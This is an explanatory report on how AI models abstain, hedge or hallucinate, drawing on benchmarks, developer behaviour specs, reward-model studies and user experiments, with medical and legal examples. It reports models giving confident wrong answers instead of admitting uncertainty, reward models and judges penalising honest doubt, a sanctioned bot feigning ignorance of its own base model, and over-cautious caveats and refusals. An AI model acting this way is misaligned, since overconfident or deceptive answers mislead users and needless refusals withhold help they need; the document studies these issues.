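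Jackson and colleagues similarly found at launch that larger open models were more accurate but did not have consistently lower hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and generally weaker model, had a better net score than several newer ones. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Claude Fable 5 later led on both accuracy and net score but came 15th on hallucination rate.

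A model can also have a low hallucination rate even if it can answer few questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues classed Claude 4.5 Haiku as relatively reliable because of its 26% rate, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published shortly before version 1.1. A model of that size can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

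### Differences between fields

No model was best in every field at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, and GPT-5.1 led in business. Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, but it did not lead overall. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

Artificial Analysis scales the scores separately within each field, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The scaled scores help in choosing a model for one field, but they can't show whether models in general know medicine better than law. Health is also a broad category, and a model might do well on anatomy but know little about rare drug interactions.

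A hospital can't easily check this with the public questions, because Artificial Analysis has released only 600, a tenth of the original set. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is too few for reliable results by field. The 42 topics average about 14 public questions each.

### What developers measure

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public questions. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions for approved users. Its net score was 57 on the Artificial Analysis scale, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

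If we treat the two net scores as equal, right and wrong answers rose by the same amount. The change is then neutral when the penalty L is 1 and harmful when L is higher. A developer who tracked only the net score would see no difference, but a hospital with a 90% threshold would be better off with the older model.

The score of 57 is much higher than the 43 that Fable 5.1 had on the board published before version 1.1, although the two models share the same weights. Easier public questions probably don't explain the gap. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions of version 1.1, the average difference was only 0.2 points. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since with 600 questions it would rarely move such a score by more than about seven points. Fallbacks may account for part of the gap, and so may Anthropic's grading of answers in three categories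 instead of four. Whatever the cause, the gap makes it unwise to compare a developer's own figure with an outside tester's figure for a rival.

Anthropic's card also reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates less than earlier models in an automated audit. This is compatible with its extra wrong answers, because the audit measures a different kind of hallucination, such as misstating what a file contains or what the user asked for. A buyer who read only the audit result could easily conclude that the model had become more careful about facts.

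OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error. It measures how often a reply contains any error and how often a reply repeats the reported one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason. Neither measure records abstention, so a model could improve by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of them.

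The conversations come from cases where earlier models failed, so a new model could look better on them without being more accurate overall, because it fails on different questions. Also, users can report only the errors they notice, so the conversations would leave out a mistake like the one about brivudine.

OpenAI also gave models a task that required searching, with the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra did. Reporting a missing tool resembles abstention, but it is probably easier, because the model can detect that the tool has failed but has no comparable signal when it holds a false belief about a drug.

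None of these results shows how the developers taught their models to abstain. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reducing hallucination was a core aim of that model's training, but that aim doesn't identify the method used. Carbon's many abstentions could come from "I don't know" examples, from a high error penalty in reinforcement learning, or from a separate rule that withholds uncertain answers. These methods would give similar benchmark scores but could fail in different ways when the questions change.

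### Medical questions with details removed

AA-Omniscience asks complete questions. In practice, a patient may leave out something important. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested for this with MedAbstain, which is based on multiple-choice questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question appears in four versions:

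1. The original question
2. The original with an added option to abstain
3. The question without the details needed to answer it
4. The incomplete question with an added option to abstain

GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove. A conformal method measured uncertainty by keeping enough options to include the right one 90% of the time. The more options the method keeps, the less certain the tested model is.

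Adding the option to abstain generally raised uncertainty far more than removing the details did. Models abstained most often when a question had both changes. Worked examples in the prompt and instructions to reason step by step barely changed how often models abstained, and larger models were not consistently better. Qwen models abstained slightly less with their built-in reasoning switched on.

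Machcha and colleagues conclude that developers should give models an explicit way to abstain. That is sensible advice, but the design exaggerates how much the option matters. Models can't abstain in the third version, so removing details without adding the option could never raise the abstention rate. Adding an option can also increase the measured uncertainty simply because there is one more option to keep. Comparing the second and fourth versions is fairer, and there models did abstain more when details were missing.

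Having the option to abstain was also far from enough to make the model abstain when it should. People reviewed a sample of the incomplete questions and judged abstention appropriate for 78% of them. They agreed with 71% of the model's abstentions, but it abstained on only 13% of the questions where they thought it should. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 49 questions and seven abstentions, five of them appropriate, so the 71% is very uncertain. The low rate of abstention is probably not due to chance, and it fits the penalty tests in *Honesty over Accuracy*, where leading models never declined a MedQA question.

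### Legal questions with the right answer removed

A lawyer may find that none of the available cases supports an argument. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests whether models cite real authorities for points those authorities don't support. It cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone made this mistake.

The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model must choose that case's holding (what the court decided) from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings fits. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the right answer.

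He tested six ordinary language models and four decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows some of the results. The last column is calculated from his published rates.

| Model | Chose a holding when none fitted | Chose "none" when one fitted | Wrong holdings, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% | 36% |
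| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% | 48% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 57% | 2% | 26% |

Gemini and pplx-decider were both 88% accurate on the original questions. They differed only when the correct holding was missing, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

Demir describes Jev as the most cautious model because it chose a holding least often when none fitted. But over the whole test it gave almost as many wrong holdings as Gemini, because it chose a wrong holding more often when the right one was among the options. Per 100 questions, choosing Jev over Gemini avoids less than one wrong holding and adds about 15 unnecessary "none" replies. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong holding were roughly 25 times as bad as an unnecessary "none" reply.

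Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, wrong holdings fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions. The share of correct results hardly changed, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. When wrong citations were weighted ten times as heavily as unnecessary checks, the best approach for most pairs of models sent more than half of all questions to a person.

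"None of these" is a correct answer to Demir's altered questions, so choosing it isn't quite the same as saying "I don't know". A model could rule out every listed holding and still answer confidently about a case it has never seen. The six language models were also cheaper products, not their developers' strongest, and ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The models that lead AA-Omniscience may have lower failure rates.

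Real assistants also differ from all three tests because they can often search. A model with a search tool can answer from documents instead of memory, but it has to detect when the documents it finds don't answer the question. Demir cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Whether users check the answers also matters. In October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted copying legal propositions from one such tool without checking them.

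## Developers' rules and the cost of declining to the user

AA-Omniscience gives every abstention zero points. An abstention can be worth more or less than that to the user, depending on where else they can take the question. A patient with a pharmacy downstairs can ask the pharmacist and loses ten minutes, but a tenant with no lawyer and an eviction hearing tomorrow may lose the case.

### A threshold that depends on the user's alternatives

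Let B be the benefit of a right answer, H the harm of a wrong one, and V the value to the user of being declined or referred. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, and declining is worth V. Answering is the better choice when

p > (V + H)/(B + H)

With B at 1 and V at 0, this is the earlier threshold L/(1 + L), with H as the penalty. With B at 1 and H at 3, the threshold varies as follows:

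| User | V | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Has a specialist at hand | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Neither gains nor loses when the assistant declines | 0 | 0.75 |
| Has nobody else to ask | −0.5 | 0.625 |

An assistant that is 70% sure should answer the last user and decline the other two.

V depends on what the user does after the assistant declines. If they turn to another source that is right with probability q and whose mistakes do the same harm, V is qB − (1 − q)H. The threshold is then q, so the assistant should answer whenever it is more reliable than that source. If reaching the source involves money or delay equivalent to a loss of c for the user, the threshold drops to q − c/(B + H). For a lawyer who is right 95% of the time and whose fee is equivalent to a loss of 1.2 points for the client, the threshold is 0.95 − 1.2/4, or 0.65.

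If the shingles patient is about to take the tablets her doctor prescribed, a bare "I don't know" has the same result as a wrong "Yes". The assistant could save her life by adding that she shouldn't take the first tablet until a pharmacist has checked it against her chemotherapy, and it needs no more knowledge of pharmacology to do so. V therefore depends partly on how the assistant declines.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

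OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists no later revision up to 24 November. The Model Spec groups its rules under five values, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

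The first Model Spec, from May 2024, was more specific. It ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous version and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the ranking is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

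A ranking doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers. This one fits a penalty of 0.1, which would make answering worthwhile above 9% confidence, but it also fits a penalty of 100, which would require 99%. It also ranks "no answer" the same for every user. For the shingles patient, "Probably yes, but check with your pharmacist first" is a hedged wrong answer, but it could easily help her more than a bare "I don't know".

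OpenAI also gives its rules different levels of authority. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" in the February 2025 version as a guideline, the weakest level, and "Provide information without giving regulated advice" as a developer-level rule. A hospital that built its own assistant could therefore change the second rule, but a patient could not. Under that rule, the assistant should give useful information on medical, legal and financial matters, with a brief note of its limits and a referral where appropriate. The rule reflects the licensing of professions, so a referral made under it does not show whether the model could have answered correctly.

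An assistant may say "I don't know" because a developer has told it to hide what it knows. In the October 2025 version of its honesty rule, OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", but allowed explicit instructions to override this. In one example, a company builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to hide the fact. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the approved reply feigns ignorance by saying that Fred isn't sure. The example concerns the bot's identity, not a medical fact, and OpenAI warned that developers who use its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies.

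Anthropic's counterpart, which it uses in training, is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to be calibrated, which means expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has and acknowledging when it doesn't know. It also treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback that is only sometimes justified, and it counts needless caveats among the faults of an over-cautious assistant. When Claude declines, it should say so rather than pass off a weaker reply as its best effort. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere.

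That last instruction is the closest either company comes to the rule that includes V, because it reduces what the user loses when the model declines. But Anthropic leaves the weighing to Claude's judgement, and neither company specifies whether a model should answer a tenant's question when it is 70% confident in its answer.

Both documents describe aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's Spec a north star. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 gave about twice as many wrong answers as abstentions on AA-Omniscience, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about acknowledging ignorance.

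Commercial pressure pushes developers both to cut caveats and to be clear about a model's limits. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary "dead ends" and caveats in response to user feedback. In August, OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The two changes are compatible if the model drops only uninformative caveats, but the notes give no figures showing whether it did.

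### People with nobody else to ask

Many people who ask an AI assistant legal questions have no lawyer to ask instead. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, collect figures for the United States. From 2000 to 2019, 27% of federal civil cases had at least one party without a lawyer. State courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and roughly three-quarters of them involve someone representing themselves. In New York eviction proceedings in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

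"Please consult an attorney" is little use to most of those tenants. If the assistant declines, they still have to file something by the deadline and will rely on a guess or a friend's advice, so declining is not necessarily safer for them.

Lou and Shin also give the best argument on the other side. People without legal training tend to bury the important facts in a long story, leave some out, and start from mistaken ideas about the law, all of which lowers p. They are also less able than a lawyer to notice when the reply is wrong, which raises H. If H is 5 instead of 3, the threshold for someone with nobody else to ask rises from 0.625 to 0.75. H would have to be 11 for that threshold to reach 0.875, which is the threshold for someone with a specialist at hand and an H of 3. So having nobody else to ask justifies answering at lower confidence, but the assistant will also have less reason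 to be confident.

Lou and Shin illustrated the fall in p by giving three small OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. They added typing errors to up to half the words, or surrounded the question with sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. The test is small, the models are old, and real litigants don't add descriptions of scenery to their questions. The researchers counted only correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models should have declined more often.

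When a litigant has left out a fact, the best reply is usually to ask for it. Lou and Shin cite AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason made them on average 24% worse at abstaining. The training that raises exam scores may therefore also make a model more likely to assume the missing fact.

Government services are a milder case. Majithia and colleagues generated 22,066 questions and reference answers from gov.uk, the British government's website. They detected so few abstentions that, with no examples in the prompt, only Kimi K2's rate was clearly above the detector's false-alarm rate of about one in 150. The detector counted an abstention only when it was at least 92.5% confident, so it may have missed some.

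Majithia and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1 on how many of its claims the reference answer supported and how many of the reference facts it covered. The models' median scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, but a minority of very poor replies pulled their mean scores down to between 0.75 and 0.87. On average, replies also made 5 to 17 more claims than the reference answer. True claims missing from the reference answer counted against the model, so the scores somewhat understate accuracy.

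These users can find every answer on a free official website. If a link to the right page is worth 0.9 of a right answer, the threshold at H = 3 is 0.975, and by that standard the models declined far too rarely. A link is worth less to people who can't navigate the site or follow official English, and they may be the most likely to ask a chatbot. Majithia and colleagues didn't test users, so their results don't show who would benefit if models declined more often.

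### Disclaimers that carry no information

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbot replies. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked language models 500 health questions. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. For replies about medical images such as mammograms and chest X-rays, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

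Whether patients lost anything depends on whether the disclaimers helped them judge which answers were likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 drug questions and gets 80 right. If it adds "I am not a doctor" to every answer, the disclaimer doesn't help a patient judge whether her own answer is one of the 20 wrong ones. If it instead adds a warning to only 30 answers, 16 of which are wrong, then 53% of the flagged answers are wrong compared with 6% of the others, so she can use the warning to decide how much to trust her answer.

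The old disclaimers seem to have been closer to the first kind. Sharma and colleagues found them more often on mental-health questions than on questions about emergencies or drug interactions, where a mistake can kill within days. On images, the more accurate models added fewer disclaimers. That trend is reasonable for a model as a whole, but it doesn't help a patient decide whether to trust a particular answer. The study counted disclaimers and did not follow patients, so it can't show that the loss of disclaimers hurt anyone.

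If the assistant can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, a blanket warning that sends everyone with a pharmacist at hand to the pharmacist is the right policy for those users. In that case p is 0.8 for every question, which is below their threshold of 0.875. A uniform warning also corrects users who think the assistant never makes mistakes. But the same policy is wrong for someone whose threshold is 0.625, and it stops being the best one once the assistant has a working confidence signal, which most of the models in the earlier experiments had to some degree.

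Developers can also put the general warning outside the reply. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare settings that let its models search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find. The notice to developers, reproduced by Releasebot, includes the warning that these settings "do not replace professional medical judgment". With the warning there, the assistant can hedge only on the answers it is unsure of, but the patient will probably never read the warning.

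### How HealthBench scores an uncertain reply

HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, tests whether a model expresses doubt in the right places. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from a range of countries and specialties wrote the criteria for marking the replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is the sum of their points divided by the highest number available for that conversation.

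One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. The physicians sorted this theme's conversations into three groups. In the first, more information from the user would reduce the doubt, so a good reply asks for it. In the second, medicine itself has no firm answer, and a good reply says so. In the third, there is no real doubt, and a reply that hedges loses credit. The groups depend on the state of medical knowledge and the details the user gave, so none is for questions that medicine has settled but the model can't answer. The shingles patient's question is of this kind, and HealthBench would put it in the third group.

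An invented set of criteria for her question shows how an abstention would score:

- The reply tells her not to take the two drugs together: +10
- It tells her to contact her cancer team before taking brivudine: +6
- It mentions that other shingles drugs don't carry this risk: +4
- It suggests that doctors disagree about the combination: −4
- It tells her the combination is safe: −10

The maximum is 20 points.

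| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "No. Do not take them together, and call your oncologist first." | 16 | 0.8 |
| "I don't know. Call your oncologist before you take it." | 6 | 0.3 |
| "Doctors disagree. Call your oncologist before you take it." | 2 | 0.1 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, it is safe, but call your oncologist before you take it." | −4 | −0.2 |
| "Yes, it is safe." | −10 | −0.5 |

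This measure is much better than plain accuracy because it rewards a useful referral and separates "I don't know" from a false claim that nobody knows. But its penalty for a wrong answer is still too small. With B at 0.8, H at 0.5 and V at 0.3, the decision rule gives a threshold of 0.8/1.3, or about 62%, so a model trained to maximise this score would tell the patient "Yes, it is safe" at 65% confidence. Physicians can't easily correct that, because no criterion may deduct more than 10 points and the harm of a fatal error far outweighs the benefit of good advice. They would have to write several criteria that all penalise the same mistake.

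The fifth row shows another weakness. The fatal answer recovers six of the ten points if it includes a referral. Those points are justified if the patient calls her oncologist, who will stop her, but not if she reads "safe" and ignores the rest.

### Choices between answering and declining

An assistant that is 60% sure of its answer has options besides giving it in full or declining. If a correct answer gains the user B = 1 point and a wrong one loses them H = 3, the full answer yields 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points on average. That is worse than declining, even for someone with nobody else to ask.

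**A less specific answer** is easier to get right. The assistant may be unable to name the shingles drug that is dangerous with capecitabine but be 95% sure that there is one. It could then say, "Some shingles drugs are dangerous with your chemotherapy, so find out whether yours is one of them." This is less useful than a full answer. If its benefit is 0.5 points and a mistake still loses 3, its expected value is 0.475 − 0.15, or about 0.33 points. That is better than declining when the user has nobody else to ask (−0.5), but worse than declining when the user has a specialist at hand (0.5). An answer can also be so vague that it is nearly always right but useless, such as "Some drugs interact."

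**A partial answer** gives the reliable parts in full and leaves out the rest, as HALT trains models to do. It suits questions with separable parts. A tenant might ask how long she has to respond to an eviction notice and what defences she can raise. If the assistant is sure only of the deadline, giving it could keep her from missing it while she looks for help with the defences. The assistant has to tell her that it has left out the defences, or she may assume she has none.

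**A stated confidence** lets each user apply their own threshold. If the assistant says an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the tenant can act on it and the client with a lawyer can call the lawyer. This is the only option that works without the assistant knowing which of them it is talking to. But the figure has to be accurate for the subject in question, and the confidence that Damani and colleagues trained was off by more than 20 points on unfamiliar questions. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec also recommended ordinary words over percentages unless the user asked for numbers. A word such as "probably" could mean 65% or 85%, a range that covers nearly the whole gap between the tenant's threshold and the client's.

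A referral is only as useful as the help it leads to. "Consult a professional" adds nothing the user didn't know. A good referral specifies someone the user can reach, how soon to contact them, what to ask and what to do in the meantime. An assistant might send the tenant to the court's self-help desk or a legal aid clinic before the date on the notice. It would tell the shingles patient to give any pharmacist the names of both drugs today, and to take no tablet until then. An assistant can also add a referral to an answer, which lowers the harm from a wrong answer (H) because someone may catch the mistake in time. If the user has nobody to ask, a referral doesn't lower H, and the assistant must again decide whether its own answer is better than the user's guess.

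## Experiments on how raters and users treat uncertain answers

A developer may write rules requiring an assistant to admit doubt, but training from human preferences reinforces whatever raters reward. If raters give lower scores to answers that express doubt, the assistant learns to leave it out, even when it is warranted.

### Doubt in the preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of overconfident wording in the models of 2023. They prompted nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to answer exam questions and express how certain they were. Most of the models used phrases of certainty ("I'm 100% certain") more often than phrases of doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe"), and 47% of the answers with a phrase of certainty were wrong. Versions of GPT and LLaMA-2 from before preference training expressed doubt more often than certainty.

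The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies in 30 phrasings that language models often use. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86. Reward models are usually trained so that a difference d between two scores gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d) that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply. The gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful replies corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one.

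The preferences in the reward model's training data were much weaker. Phrases of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Phrases of certainty appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. So raters chose a text with a phrase of doubt about 47% of the time, and one with a phrase of certainty about 48%. In direct comparisons, they chose texts expressing doubt 8% less often than texts expressing certainty and 9% less often than plain texts. They also preferred plain texts to texts expressing certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters dislike doubt but don't particularly like certainty.

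Texts that hedge may also be worse in other ways, so the counts can't establish that they lost these comparisons because they hedged. The reward-model test better isolates the effect of phrasing because it changed nothing else, but it covers one small model and very short replies. Together, the results suggest that a reward model can learn a near-certain preference from a slight imbalance in its data.

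### Stated confidence and a repair without an answer key

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias towards high stated confidence. They took pairs of better and worse replies from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and compared two copies of the same reply, one ending with a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the reply was the worse one of its pair.

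Leng and colleagues offer two repairs. One fine-tunes the reward model to favour high confidence on the better replies and low confidence on the worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during reinforcement learning:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the reply with its confidence figure removed, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, the formula gives these results:

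| Reward without the figure (r) | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.5 | Confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both repairs generally lowered calibration error on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B while roughly maintaining or improving accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the first repair cut Llama's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

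Neither repair needs an answer key, which saves money in a specialist field but is also the main weakness, because a reply counts as good if the reward model scores it highly. If the reward model gives a high score to a fluent statement that shingles antivirals don't interact with chemotherapy, the second repair raises the reward for making that statement with full confidence. The adjustment is also linear in s, so unlike the Brier score it always gives the highest reward to a confidence of 0% or 100%.

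### Reward models in 2026

The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used and the top-ranked model on RewardBench2. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A reward model that can do the task should rank these replies as OpenAI's first Model Spec does, with hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones.

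All five models preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when only the right answer was hedged. All five are openly available. The leading laboratories seldom publish their own models, so the size of the bias in those models is unknown.

Fein and colleagues reduced the reward models' bias against hedged answers by finding the direction in each model's activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, then removing that component before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. After the change, each model scored plain wording higher on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it ranked them wrongly. The reward models evidently had some information about their own reliability, which the bias against hedging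 had outweighed.

The same method was less reliable on confidence labels. For one model, the correlation between the label it preferred and the correctness of the answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at full strength, so the method had also removed useful information. The researchers didn't measure whether an assistant trained with the repaired models would hedge at better moments.

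*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias shifts training pressure towards others. It notes that models can write longer replies when unsure because they qualify and elaborate more. A developer who penalises length could therefore unintentionally penalise expressions of uncertainty.

### Language models as judges

Language models that grade answers directly have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds phrases of doubt or certainty to answers without changing their content. In one part, five judge models, given reference answers, marked answers to trivia and search questions as correct or incorrect. The table shows how many of GPT-4's correct answers each judge accepted.

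| Judge | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Every judge except GPT-4 Turbo marked the hedged answers down. Some of the losses may have occurred because judges treated a hedged answer as declining to answer. One of the added hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably interpret that way. The AA-Omniscience grader similarly counts some replies that contain a guess as declining.

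That excuse is weaker for a second test, in which Llama 3 70B compared replies from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It preferred the stronger model's replies 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added phrases of doubt to those replies. Changing the judge's prompt reduced the bias but didn't remove it. All these judges are now old models, and larger ones tended to be steadier, so current judges may do better.

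Hedges hardly affected how accurately people did the same marking task. Nine annotators, three for each version of 100 answers, were 87.3% accurate on both plain answers and answers with phrases of certainty, and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. This is the best evidence that human raters needn't penalise doubt. But these annotators had the reference answer, which a rater comparing two replies about chemotherapy usually lacks.

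### How users act on doubt

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin. The participants chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin for about 90% of the openings that expressed certainty and chose to look up the answer for about 90% of those that expressed doubt. They also relied on Marvin for about 90% of the plain openings, which expressed neither, so people rely on an assistant that leaves out its doubt about as often as on one that claims certainty.

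In a longer version, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds, saw full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking up the answer.

| Marvin's wording | Good decisions in the misleading rounds | Good decisions in the other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches correctness | – | 97% |
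| Five confident wrong answers early on | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers early on | 66% | 98% |

Marvin's needless doubt hurt people's performance more at first than its false confidence did, but they recovered from it completely. People who had seen false confidence still did worse in later rounds, even though Marvin's wording had become reliable. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

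The effect of a hedge can also depend on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar task with bilingual speakers in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. Participants relied too heavily on confident answers in all five languages, and they were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so they probably learn less from a hedge. GPT-4o likewise hedged more in Japanese, using weak phrases in 59% of its answers when prompted to express its certainty.

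Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how people respond to AI answers that express doubt about medical questions. The 404 US participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions, using any sources they liked. One group had no AI. The other groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems").

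| | No AI | Plain answers | General doubt | First-person doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and their accuracy rose by about nine points. General expressions of doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Participants who saw the general wording more often attributed the uncertainty to conflicting sources or a hard question, while those who saw the first-person wording more often attributed it to the system. This difference matters for the shingles patient, who should be told that the assistant doesn't know the answer, rather than that there is no known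 medical answer.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether a particular answer was wrong. It worked like a general warning about an unreliable system. In the first-person group, 34% of participants' final answers drew on their own web search when the AI hedged, compared with 23% when it didn't.

A rough calculation from the last two rows shows that an AI giving plain answers would have to be right about 75% of the time before people did better with it than without it, because they gain 10.6 points when it is right and lose 31.7 when it is wrong. If the AI expresses doubt in the first person, 58% is enough. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate system in the same way, and the split into right and wrong answers was an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

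First-person doubt also made participants less willing to use the system, even though it had helped them. On a five-point scale, their willingness fell from 3.25 with plain answers to 2.91 with first-person doubt. A developer who trains on user approval would therefore discourage the assistant from expressing doubt.

### What people think the model knows

A model's internal confidence often predicts its errors better than its readers do. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and on exam questions they mostly overestimated the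 models' accuracy.

The researchers varied the explanations from nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", to a median of 64 to 115 words. Greater length alone made people more confident but didn't help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the short ones, a difference that could be chance. A short "I don't know" is therefore at a disadvantage against a long wrong answer, regardless of how raters view doubt.

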